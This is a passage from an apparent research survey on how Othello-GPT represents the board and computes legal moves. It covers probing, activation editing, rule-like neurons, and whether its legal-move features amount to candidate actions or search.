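A change of labels largely reversed that conclusion. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) labelled each square "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" refers to the player about to move. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, up from about 75% with the old ones. A direction that always means "mine" corresponds to black on Black's turn and white on White's, so a linear probe for black can't rely on it.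 The new labels also suit the flanking rule, which depends only on which discs are the player's and which are the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that accuracy rose from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% in later layers, and that such a probe worked even on a single-layer network.

Finding the empty squares is easy, because a square that appears in the list of moves stays occupied. A probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones with 98.9% accuracy after the first attention step. Working out the discs' colours is much harder, since a disc can turn over many times. An ordinary program would replay the game one move at a time, which can take 60 steps, but the network has only eight layers. It also can't start from the board it computed for the previous move, because that board exists only in later layers, which can't feed into earlier ones.

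The network seems to approximate each disc's colour and then correct it. Nanda and colleagues found attention heads that attend only to the current player's earlier moves, and others that attend only to the opponent's. According to a bachelor's thesis written up in 2025, these heads roughly average a square's colour over previous moves, with more weight on recent moves and on moves that flipped the disc. A simplified model of this process matched the real attention steps on 81.8% of occupied squares.

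Each layer also has a feed-forward step with 2,048 neurons, some of which apply local rules. For example, one neuron in layer 1 (researchers usually number the layers from 0 to 7) responds when the last move was on A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't depend on the discs' colours, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it.

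Othello-GPT appears to build a single record of the board. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) removed the directions that a linear probe used after layer 5 and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe was 33% accurate, compared with 99.4% for the original, which is no better than guessing among three labels. This makes a second linear copy in that layer very unlikely, though it doesn't rule out a nonlinear one. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) found that the record is less accurate for squares that don't affect the next legal moves.

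### How editing the board changes the predicted moves

In the example row, turning the disc on square 4 white would make square 5 legal for Black, because the white disc would lie between squares 3 and 5. Erasing the disc on square 2 would stop the row from making square 1 legal. If the network works out legal moves from its record of the board, editing the record should change its predictions in the same way.

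Li and colleagues tested this on 1,000 positions by adjusting the activations until their probe classified one disc as a different colour. They took the network's N highest-ranked squares, where N was the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted the illegal squares included and the legal squares missed. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors after the edits, compared with 2.68 without them. The edits worked equally well on boards that no legal game could produce, which is strong evidence that the network applies something like the flanking rule rather than just associating familiar boards with lists of moves.

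Nanda and colleagues got similar results by simply adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at every layer. Changing a disc's colour this way left an average of 0.10 errors, and erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02.

Editing can also show which squares matter to a prediction. Li and colleagues changed the squares of a position one at a time and measured how much the probability of the network's top move fell. Almost all of the largest falls came from changing the discs that made the move legal. A second network, trained on human championship games, also depended on many other squares, as expected if it had learned something about good play.

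Brodjian and colleagues used edits to find where the network goes from representing the board to working out the legal moves. In their own network of the same size, edits to a single layer's output worked best after the fourth and fifth layers and failed from the sixth layer (layer 5 in the usual numbering) onwards. By then the network had apparently started to work out the legal moves, so it was too late to change them by editing the represented board.

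Brodjian and colleagues also trained networks on simplified versions of Othello. Two versions let players place a disc next to any of their own discs without flanking anything, and two left out flipping discs. For each network, they scored edits from −1, if the predictions on the affected squares still matched the original board, to +1, if they matched the edited one. The probe's score below is the share of errors it removes compared with always guessing a square's most common state.

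| Rules | Probe's score for reading the board | Score for editing with the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | 0.975 | +0.82 |
| Place next to own disc, discs turn over | 0.947 | +0.35 |
| Place next to own disc, discs never turn over | 0.988 | −0.23 |
| Standard placement, discs never turn over | 1.000 | −0.95 |

The last version shows most clearly why a probe can succeed where an edit fails. If discs never turn over, standard placement fills the same chequerboard in every game, so each square can only ever have one colour. A probe can infer that colour perfectly from whether the square is occupied, but the network does not need to represent colour separately, and editing it has no effect. The success of edits in standard Othello is therefore evidence about how that network uses its board representation, which accurate probes alone could not provide.

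### Neurons that detect legal moves

The flanking rule amounts to a list of patterns. Square 1 in the example is legal because it is empty, square 2 holds an opposing disc and square 3 holds one of the player's discs. A longer pattern would have opposing discs on squares 2 and 3 and the player's disc on square 4. Across all directions and lengths, each square has 15 to 18 patterns that can make it legal, and the whole board has 1,036.

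In 2024, a team of four researchers looked for neurons that detect these patterns. They treated each neuron as a yes-or-no test, which gives "yes" when its activation exceeds some threshold, and compared the answers with 60,000 board positions. Their measure was the F1 score:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of the neuron's detections that are correct, and R is the share of positions containing one of its patterns that it detects. The team found 610 neurons with an F1 above 0.99 for a group of patterns that all make the same square legal. They excluded neurons whose patterns covered several squares, because a neuron that is always active would trivially detect that some move is legal. In layers 4 to 6, such single-square neurons detected 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns. Lowering the F1 threshold to 0.9 and removing the single-square restriction raised this to 90.6%.

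The team then ablated neurons in board positions that contained the patterns those neurons detect. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and changed that of other squares by only 0.03%. The effect on the corresponding move is probably small because several neurons often detect the same pattern, so the rest can still promote the move when one is missing.

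Singh and colleagues, two of whom were on the 2024 team, automated the search. They fitted a decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from at most four successive tests of the board, such as whether D1 is the opponent's. The tests could also use the last move and which discs it had flipped. In layer 5, the trees predicted 913 of the 2,048 neurons with an R² above 0.7. When Singh and colleagues replaced well-described neurons with their trees' predictions, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing those neurons instead made it much less accurate, especially in layers 5 and 6.

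This shows that the neurons matter, but not that each does what its tree describes. For a more specific test, the researchers picked two patterns for every square, such as a diagonal and a row that could each make H3 legal. They ablated the neurons whose trees matched the first pattern, then compared positions where only the first pattern was present with positions where only the second was. If the trees are right, the ablation should do much more damage in the first group. The averages for the 48 squares outside the central 4 by 4 block were:

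| Effect on the legal square | Matching pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in logit | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Cases where probability fell below 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Cases where probability fell below 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The ablation clearly does more damage to the matching pattern, although the difference ranges from twofold to tenfold depending on the measure. It is smaller when the averages include the squares nearest the centre, where the computation seems to be spread across more neurons. In nearly two thirds of cases, the square also kept at least a tenth of its probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms they haven't found must also help to predict legal moves.

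An ablated square's logit often ends up between those of the legal and illegal squares. In one position, the logit of D1 fell from 8.56 to 4.05, while those of illegal squares were about 2.19. If the other legal squares stayed near 8.56, D1 would be only about 1% as likely as each of them, but still about six times as likely as an illegal square. D1 would therefore remain among the network's top K moves, so a test that counted only illegal moves in the top K would miss almost all of the damage.

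### Suppression in the last layer and partial promotion of illegal squares

Layer 7 also has neurons that detect the patterns for particular squares, but ablating them raised the probability of the corresponding move by 15% on average. Nearly all of their output weights lower the logit of the move they detect. This seems strange at first, since the network is supposed to predict legal moves.

The 2024 team suspects that a neuron that detects a legal move makes that move less likely because the correct probability for each of the K legal moves is the same, 1/K. Suppose, with invented numbers, that earlier layers add 2 to a square's logit for each line that makes it legal. A square that is legal through two lines would then have a logit 2 higher than a square that is legal through one, and would be about 7.4 times as likely (e² ≈ 7.4), when the two should be equally likely. Neurons in the last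 layer could correct this by lowering the logits of squares that earlier layers had promoted too strongly. The team didn't test this explanation directly.

The team applied the logit lens, which Sandmann and colleagues used on Leela, to each layer. The logits of legal moves gradually rose across layers, and those of illegal moves fell. However, before the last layers, empty squares next to a disc tended to have higher logits than other illegal squares, even when a move there would flank no discs. Judging by the example row alone, square 5 is such a square for Black and square 6 isn't.

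The network probably uses a rough rule that a legal move must be next to an occupied square. The rule is true, because a move must flank an opposing disc, but many squares that satisfy it are illegal. Other neurons depend mostly on the move number, which could help because corners can't be legal in the first few moves and are more likely to be legal later. Such rules raise or lower a square's logit before the network has checked for the exact pattern of discs that makes the move legal, so an intermediate logit doesn't mean the network has already computed that the move is legal.

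### Whether single neurons implement the rules

The 2024 team's best guess was that Othello-GPT has learned many independent rules of thumb rather than one compact procedure for applying the flanking rule, though they acknowledged they couldn't rule out that it has such a procedure as well. The distinction may also be less sharp than it sounds. If a programmer wrote a loop to check every square in every direction, and a parallel computer ran all the checks at once, someone inspecting the computer would see only many local checks.

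Researchers disagree more about whether a single neuron is the right unit for describing the rules. The 2025 thesis describes individual neurons that seemed to flip particular discs, and tries to explain this part of the calculation with them. For each move, the experiment kept only the neurons matched to the rules that applied and set the rest to their average activations. This worked no better than averaging every neuron, except in later layers, where so many neurons matched that most were kept. The thesis presents this as mild evidence against single-neuron rules, but notes that the experiment tested only one set of rules and that its code may have contained a mistake.

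That experiment concerned how the network updates the board. The evidence for the role of single neurons is much stronger for the later step of detecting legal moves, and the decision trees of Singh and colleagues also worked best in layers 5 and 6. Still, more than half of the neurons in layer 5 fell short of the study's threshold. Some of these may follow rules too long for the trees to express, and others may work only in groups.

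A University of California thesis, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, found a different pattern in a network that plays on a 6×6 board. It used features from transcoders, which are trained to stand in for the network's feed-forward steps using only a few active features at a time. Decision trees described 58.1% of the features in layer 0 with an F1 above 0.99, but only 1.8% in layer 5.

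This seems to contradict the finding that rule-like neurons are concentrated in later layers, but the two studies differ in the board, the units and the threshold, and an F1 above 0.99 is much stricter than an R² above 0.7. The thesis attributes most of the failures to missing descriptions of the board, not to the limits of decision trees, so better descriptions might reveal more rules in the later layers. For now, the measured share of the network that follows simple rules depends heavily on how researchers divide the network up and what they count as a good description.

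Late in the game, the network may also use shortcuts that don't need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer where a probe decoded all 64 squares correctly with the first layer where the logit lens ranked only legal moves at the top. From about move 30, the legal moves often reached the top at an earlier layer than the one where the probe got the board right. This also happened when the probe had to be right only about the discs that made each move legal. Most empty squares are legal near the end, so information about which squares are empty and what surrounds them may be enough. Editing the network's representation of the board still worked in these positions, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without an edit. The network therefore probably combines a quick estimate with a calculation from the board.

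The middle layers seem to affect the output mainly through the last attention step, rather than by adding directly to the logits of legal moves. In an experiment from the 2025 thesis, the last feed-forward step received only the activations from layer 0 and the output of the last attention step. The network's top move was then illegal 0.061% of the time, compared with 0.007% normally. Ablating a pattern neuron in layer 5 could therefore change the output mostly through the last attention step.

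### Two sets of rules in one network

A network that learns two versions of Othello can show whether its choice of legal moves is separate from its representation of the board. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained one network on a mixture of standard Othello and a variant in which only the discs at the two ends of a flanked line turn over. Both games use the same flanking rule for legal moves, but the same sequence of moves can produce different boards, and therefore different legal moves.

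If the moves so far are possible in both games, the best prediction averages over the two:

P(a) = P(game 1) · [a legal in game 1] / K₁ + P(game 2) · [a legal in game 2] / K₂

Each square bracket equals 1 if the move is legal in that game and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the two games are equally likely and have 10 and 8 legal moves. A move that is legal in both should get a probability of 11.25%, and a move that is legal only in the first should get 5%. These ideal probabilities differ only because the network can't distinguish the two games.

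The network uses largely the same representation of the board for both games. Adding a probe direction learned from one game edited the board representation in the other almost as well as adding one learned from that other game. The network distinguishes the games by adding a signal in its fourth and fifth layers, mostly on squares where the two boards differ. Chawla and colleagues found that a short path carries this signal and includes a single attention head in the fifth layer.

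Chawla and colleagues then changed the signal in positions possible in both games and measured the probability given to moves legal in only one. Moves legal only in standard Othello normally received 48% of this probability. Pushing the signal one way raised their share to 68%, and pushing it the other way lowered it to 1%. They also found that adding a direction for the variant game in the fifth layer shifted the network's predictions towards the variant's legal moves but hardly changed how well probes could read the variant's board. They infer that the network keeps information about both boards and adjusts how much each contributes to the predicted moves.

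### Probes for legal and illegal moves

Cao and colleagues approached legality from the other direction, by asking what happens in the network after someone makes an illegal move. They sorted illegal moves into three kinds:

- moves onto an occupied square, such as squares 2 to 4 in the example row;
- moves onto an empty square that flank nothing for either player, such as square 6;
- moves that would be legal only for the opponent, such as square 5 on Black's turn.

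The examples assume that no other line makes these squares legal. Linear probes were trained on the activations after layer 5, using inputs that had the same opening moves but ended with either the legal move from the game or an illegal one. Since only the last move differed, a probe couldn't succeed by detecting how far the game had progressed.

One probe separated legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94, so a randomly chosen illegal move had a 94% chance of scoring higher for illegality than a randomly chosen legal one. Another probe classified moves as legal or as one of three kinds of violation with 78% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. It did worst on moves onto occupied squares, which is surprising because they are the easiest violations to define.

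The network therefore carries information about which player could legally make a move, as well as whether the move touches other discs. But the probes read the activations after the network has received the move as input, when it is already predicting the reply. A successful probe therefore shows that a broken rule can be detected afterward, not that the network had marked the move as illegal beforehand. The pattern neurons are better evidence about what happens before a move, since they are active before the next move is made.

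Cao and colleagues also found a sign of illegal moves that can be measured without labelled examples. They measured how far the activations moved from one turn to the next and compared it with the usual distance at that point in a game. Illegal moves tended to shift the activations a shorter distance. A score based on this difference detected illegal moves with an AUROC of about 0.68. The AUROC rose to about 0.75 when they instead measured the distance between features from one kind of sparse autoencoder, which decomposes activations into a larger set of features with few active at a time. The scores for legal and illegal moves still overlapped a great deal. All of these results are correlations, and Cao and colleagues leave it to later work to test the effect of pushing the activations towards an illegal move.

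## Whether Othello-GPT's legal-move features are candidate actions

Each legal-move feature in Othello-GPT specifies one move and is active whether or not that move comes next, so it meets two of the three conditions for a represented candidate action. It is unclear whether it meets the third, which requires a later step in the network to accept or reject the move by operating on the feature. The evidence favours the view that the features only describe the position, but the case against this view is stronger than it first appears.

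Legal moves are an ordinary way to describe a position. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a philosophical account that uses Othello-GPT as an example, treats the set of legal next moves as a property of the board. The board has this property even if nobody is about to play.

### Many moves marked at once

In a position with ten legal moves, separate neurons can mark all ten on a single input, including the nine that won't come next, so this can't be a result of averaging over inputs. In this respect, the evidence that several options are represented at once is clearer than the evidence from recordings in monkeys and rats.

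However, ten facts about legality would look exactly the same as ten candidate actions. Checking whether the marks also appear when only one move is legal would help. They very probably do, since the pattern neurons match their patterns almost perfectly whatever else is legal. This weakens the case that the marks are candidate actions but doesn't refute it, because a program that lists its options would still list one if it were the only option.

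Another check is whether the marked moves compete. When the 2024 team ablated pattern neurons, the probabilities of the other squares barely changed, but this doesn't rule out competition. Probabilities must add up to 1, so the corresponding move's average loss of 1.5 percentage points adds an average of only about 0.025 points to each of the 59 other squares, whatever the mechanism. The raw logits of the other legal moves would be more informative. If they rose when one move lost its mark, some earlier step would have to connect the moves, as the inhibiting connections between directions do in the Sokoban network.

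### Whether anything ranks the moves

*How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) points out that random training games contain legal but poor moves, so the training involves no long-term strategy. To measure how close a network comes to the ideal of equal probabilities for all legal moves, Chawla and colleagues used the score

α = 1 − D(P‖Q) / D(P‖U)

P is the ideal distribution, Q is the network's, and U gives every move on the board the same probability. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. A perfect network scores 1, and the network for standard Othello scored 0.995.

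A score of 0.995 leaves some room for preferences among legal moves. If ten moves are legal and all the error comes from differences among them, their probabilities could differ from 10% by about 1.4 points on average. Researchers could check whether better moves tend to get higher probabilities. A clear correlation would be surprising, since training penalizes any such preference.

The network does have information that could help evaluate moves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained transformers to report which colour had more discs, which decides the winner at the end of a game. A transformer already trained to predict Othello moves reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. So the first transformer had probably learned something that made the count easier to compute. But the count describes the present board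 rather than the result of a particular move, and nothing suggests that the network used it before the extra training.

The closest thing to a score for each move is how strongly the earlier layers promote it. If the 2024 team is right, the last layer lowers the scores of legal moves that earlier layers promoted too much. The opposite happens in the Sokoban network, where one direction's small lead grows until the network picks it. A network that used these scores to choose between legal moves would gain nothing by evening them out.

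Othello-GPT therefore gives no sign of passing the test for scoring, though failing that test counts only modestly against candidates.

### Demoting a move without changing the facts

Editing the represented board doesn't show that the network holds options, because changing a disc also changes which moves are legal.

Ablating pattern neurons looks more promising, because it makes a legal move less likely and probably leaves the earlier record of the discs intact. But those neurons may be the network's only record that the move is legal. Singh and colleagues measured the effect on the output but did not test whether later layers still represented the move as legal. In the masking network, weakening a legality mark also lowers a move's probability, even though no option is involved.

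Chawla and colleagues came closest to editing the moves separately from the description of the discs. Their edit to the fifth layer of their two-game network made it favour the variant's moves while barely changing its description of the discs, even on squares where the two games' boards differ.

But the edit did change another fact, which was the game the network treated the moves as belonging to. Legality depends on the rules as well as the discs. The edit also favoured the variant's moves as a group, much as moving the cheese changed an agent's moves throughout a maze. An edit to one option should change that option's move and affect the others only through a comparison.

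A different pair of games supports this reply. In the second variant, players place a disc next to one of their own and remove flanked discs instead of turning them over. For this pair, the edit worked in the second and third layers but had almost no effect in the fifth. Editing the second layer also raised the accuracy of a probe for the variant's board from 67.1% to 77.4%, so switching the network to this game did change its description of the discs.

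Neither experiment lowers the probability of a single move while checking that the network still represents it as legal, so no result yet passes the test by separate edits.

### Illegal moves that rise and then fall

The best argument for candidates comes from what happens to illegal moves between layers. It has four premises:

1. Before the last layers, empty squares next to a disc tend to have higher logits than other illegal squares, even if a move there would flank nothing.
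2. Raising the logit of a square amounts to proposing a move there.
3. Later layers lower the squares that fail the flanking rule, which amounts to rejecting those proposals.
4. A state that a later step can reject in this way is a represented candidate action.

The observation in the first premise is sound, though it comes from the logit lens, whose rankings the network never uses. The second and third premises are more doubtful, because partial rules that add up would produce the same rise and fall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one rule adds 3 to a square's logit if the square is next to a disc, and a later rule subtracts 4 if no line makes it legal. The logit of an illegal square next to a disc rises to 3, then falls to −1. The later rule depends only on the board and would give the same result if it came first, so it isn't rejecting a proposal.

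If the network really proposes and rejects moves, the later step must depend on the earlier one. It would subtract 4 only from squares that an earlier step had proposed. Removing the adjacency signal would then distinguish the two explanations:

| Illegal square next to a disc | Rules that add up | Proposing and rejecting |
|---|---|---|
| Logit after the early layers | 3 | 3 |
| Final logit | −1 | −1 |
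| Final logit with the adjacency signal removed | −4 | 0 |

In a real network the effects wouldn't add up so exactly, but the direction of the change should still be informative. A researcher would have to remove the signal without disturbing the record of which squares are occupied, since the later rule also depends on it.

Evidence about the last layer favours the view that the network adds together the effects of rules over the view that it proposes moves and then rejects illegal ones. The layer's pattern neurons lower the logits of legal moves, which a rejection step should leave unchanged. Evening out the probabilities explains this better. But these neurons are only part of the layer. Singh and colleagues excluded the last layer when they replaced neurons with decision trees, because it seemed to clean up the output in ways that simple rules don't easily explain. Some of that cleanup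 might be the rejection of illegal moves.

### When checking legality counts as search

Even if the network only adds up the outputs of its rules, it still evaluates every square in some sense. Let the set of options C be the 60 playable squares, and let V(a) be 1 if move a is legal and 0 if it isn't. A network that computes V for each square and outputs one with the highest value satisfies the formula for generate-and-evaluate search. The broader account by NicholasKees and janus might also cover such a network.

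This is a fair objection to the claim that Othello-GPT involves no evaluation. But it makes the notion of search so broad that an image classifier would count as searching through its labels, as would any network that answers a yes-or-no question about each item in a fixed list.

The squares in this search are candidates for the label "legal", not for the next move. The chess engine and the website described earlier could both discard illegal moves, but only the engine would then choose one of the rest. Once Othello-GPT has identified the legal moves, no known step inside the network selects one of them. A program outside the network picks the highest-ranked square or draws one at random.

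On present evidence, Othello-GPT's legal-move features describe the state of the board. Some doubt remains because the network's task depends only on legality, so a feature meaning "this move is legal" and one meaning "this move is acceptable" would be active on the same squares and have the same effect on the output. The descriptive reading is better because it explains the results without assuming a process for choosing moves that nobody has found.

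### Boards grouped by their legal moves

The network's description of the board may itself depend on which moves are available. The evidence comes from what Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe, which trains a network a little further on a new task and examines how the network generalizes, rather than reading its activations.

For Othello, they gave every board a random label of 0 or 1 and trained the network on 100 move sequences with the labels of the boards they led to. They then had it predict labels for other sequences, and repeated the whole procedure with 100 sets of labels. A network that organizes sequences by board should give the same label to two sequences that reach the same board. For different boards, its labels should agree only by chance. If m(x) is the label the network predicts for sequence x, the two measures are:

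- respecting the board = P(m(x) = m(x′)), for sequences that reach the same board;
- distinguishing boards = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′)), for sequences that reach different boards.

On both rescaled scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. All the sequences came from 210 ten-move openings that used the same moves in different orders, so the network couldn't succeed just by detecting which squares were full.

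The transformer was trained on 20 million games, and its top-ranked move was legal 99.9% of the time. It scored 0.703 for respecting the board and 0.624 for distinguishing boards. A transformer without that training scored 0.708 and 0.843, so learning to predict Othello moves didn't improve the first score and lowered the second.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the network was grouping different boards that have the same legal moves, so they calculated the second score separately for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different ones. It was 0.458 for the first group and 0.625 for the second. The score was also lower for the first group in four other types of network. In a separate experiment, they trained networks to reconstruct the whole board. Even when the reconstruction was wrong, it often had the same legal moves as the true board.

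The gap is good evidence that legal moves help organize what the network has learned, but it explains little of the low overall score. Pairs with different legal moves scored 0.625, almost the same as the 0.624 for all pairs, so pairs with the same legal moves must have been rare. The network often failed to distinguish boards even when their legal moves differed. The test also covers only the first ten moves of the game, around one chosen board.

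These results are consistent with the probes that read nearly every square correctly, because a network can contain a fact without relying on it when it learns a new task from 100 examples. The transformer's advantage in counting discs also shows that earlier training helped with some facts about the whole board.

Rofin and colleagues suggest why legal moves have this influence. They separated three sources of the training signal for a feature at a given point in the game: predicting the next move, helping with later predictions, and sharing weights with calculations at other points. They then estimated how much each source contributed to representing each square. For squares that affect the next legal moves, the 95% interval for the contribution of next-move prediction was 2.85 to 12.38 on their scale. For other squares, it was −4.69 to 2.74, so next-move prediction made no clear contribution.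 The network learns about those squares mainly because they may matter later or because the same weights are useful at other points in the game.

This makes it harder to distinguish describing a situation from representing actions. If the network treats two boards alike because they allow the same moves, part of its description is about which moves are available. But that is a fact about the description's content, not about how the network uses it. Similarly, a road map that leaves out footpaths because drivers can't use them still shows the roads without marking a route.

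The test by separate edits is also hard to apply in practice, because it requires the network's description to stay fixed while an option changes. If the description is partly organized around legal moves, editing an option might change the description too. Researchers would need to check whether some facts that don't affect the next legal moves, such as the colours of distant discs, stayed the same, but Othello-GPT represents these facts least accurately.

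### Networks trained on skilled play

A network trained on good players' games can predict their moves better if it ranks the legal ones. Li and colleagues trained their championship network on about 140,000 real games. Its top-ranked move was illegal 5.17% of the time, far more often than for the network trained on random games.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, compared these two networks in more detail. They noted that a network can easily predict one legal move even if it represents very little about the board. They therefore tested whole sequences of later moves, counting a sequence as accepted if the network gave every move in it a probability above 1%. If two openings lead to the same board, the network should accept the same continuations after both. When the boards differ and a continuation is legal after only one opening,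 the network should accept it only after that opening. They also replaced some of each network's moves with random legal ones and checked whether the rest of the game stayed legal.

| | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|
| Same board, same continuations accepted | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Different boards, share of the network's distinctions that are correct | 0.65 | 0.99 |
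| Different boards, share of true distinctions found | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Legal games with 1% of moves replaced | 66% | 99% |
| Legal games with 10% of moves replaced | 5% | 97% |

The first three results are hard to interpret for a network that predicts skilled play. Such a network may give a terrible but legal move a probability below 1%, which the test would count as rejecting the move. Its predictions for the same board may also reasonably differ after different openings, since the order of moves may indicate how strong the players are. The results with replaced moves don't have this problem, because the network fails that test only if its top-ranked move is illegal. These results are strong evidence that the championship network doesn't apply the rules reliably in unfamiliar positions.

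However, skilled play may not be the cause. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained several types of network on different numbers of games. A GPT-2 trained only on 20,000 championship games made illegal predictions 17.7% of the time, compared with 26.8% for one trained on 20,000 random games. Training on the full championship collection lowered the error rate to 5.6%, while training on 200,000 random games lowered it only to 13.6%. This suggests that much of the difference between the original networks comes from the random-game network having millions more games to learn from. It doesn't show that the championship networks had learned the rules better, because each network was tested on positions from its own kind of game, and human games are probably more repetitive.

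Chess results are also evidence against the idea that training on skilled play makes networks choose illegal moves. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested networks by having an opponent play legal moves until the network replied with an illegal one. An opponent that moved at random succeeded in 67.3% of games against a network trained on 10 million random games, but in 10.7% against one trained on 16 million human games.

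Their study identifies a more relevant problem: predicting skilled moves doesn't teach a network to distinguish illegal moves from strategically bad ones, because both are unlikely to come next and should have low logits. A low logit for a legal move could mean that the network evaluated the move poorly or that it failed to recognize the move as legal. Researchers looking for rejected candidates in a championship network would first have to separate these two cases.

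Good play doesn't show that a network scores options internally either. *Word Play for Playing Othello (Reverses)* (2022) reports that a GPT-2 network trained on human games followed common advice, such as not leaving isolated discs next to an open corner. The network could do this by recognizing positions in which people play certain moves. *OLIVAW* (2021) describes a program that reached world-class strength after about 50,000 games against itself, using a learned estimate of who is winning and a small amount of search per move. This program does score options, but its search runs outside the network.

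### How the same features could become candidates

Whether a feature is a represented candidate action depends, by definition, on how the network uses it. A legal-move feature could therefore become one without changing, if later steps evaluated the moves it marks and chose between them. Researchers could test this by adding such steps to Othello-GPT.

Researchers would start with the network trained on random games, because it predicts legal moves well, and freeze its layers up to the last one that promotes legal moves. They would then add new layers and train only those to choose the best move, using evaluations from a strong Othello engine. The legal-move features would stay the same, so any change in their role would have to come from the new layers.

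Researchers would next look for a value attached to each move. A probe could suggest where to look, but it might succeed by calculating the value from information about the board. So they would lower the supposed value of the best move within its normal range and check whether the network switched to the second-best move. The legal-move feature and later readouts of the board should stay the same, and restoring the value should reverse the switch. If nothing changed, they would have no evidence of scoring to connect with the legal-move features.

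Finding such a value would show that the enlarged network scores moves, but not that it uses the legal-move features as its candidates. The new layers might compute a value for all 60 squares directly from the board and use the legal-move features only to veto illegal ones. Alternatively, they might evaluate only the moves that those features mark. Editing the features would distinguish these designs:

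| Edit | The feature works as a veto | The feature works as a candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the feature for the best move | The network drops the move, but its value remains | The network drops the move, and its value disappears |
| Add the feature for an illegal square | The square competes with a value it already had | The network computes a new value for the square |

If the enlarged network used a legal-move feature only to veto moves, the feature would still be a state feature, and the candidate actions would be represented elsewhere in the network. But if the values of moves depended on these features, the same neurons that describe the rules in Othello-GPT would represent candidate actions in the enlarged network.

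As a control, the researchers should train identical new layers to predict random legal moves. That task doesn't require computing move values, so lowering a move's supposed value in those layers shouldn't have the same effect. If it did, the edit would probably just be pushing the output away from that move.
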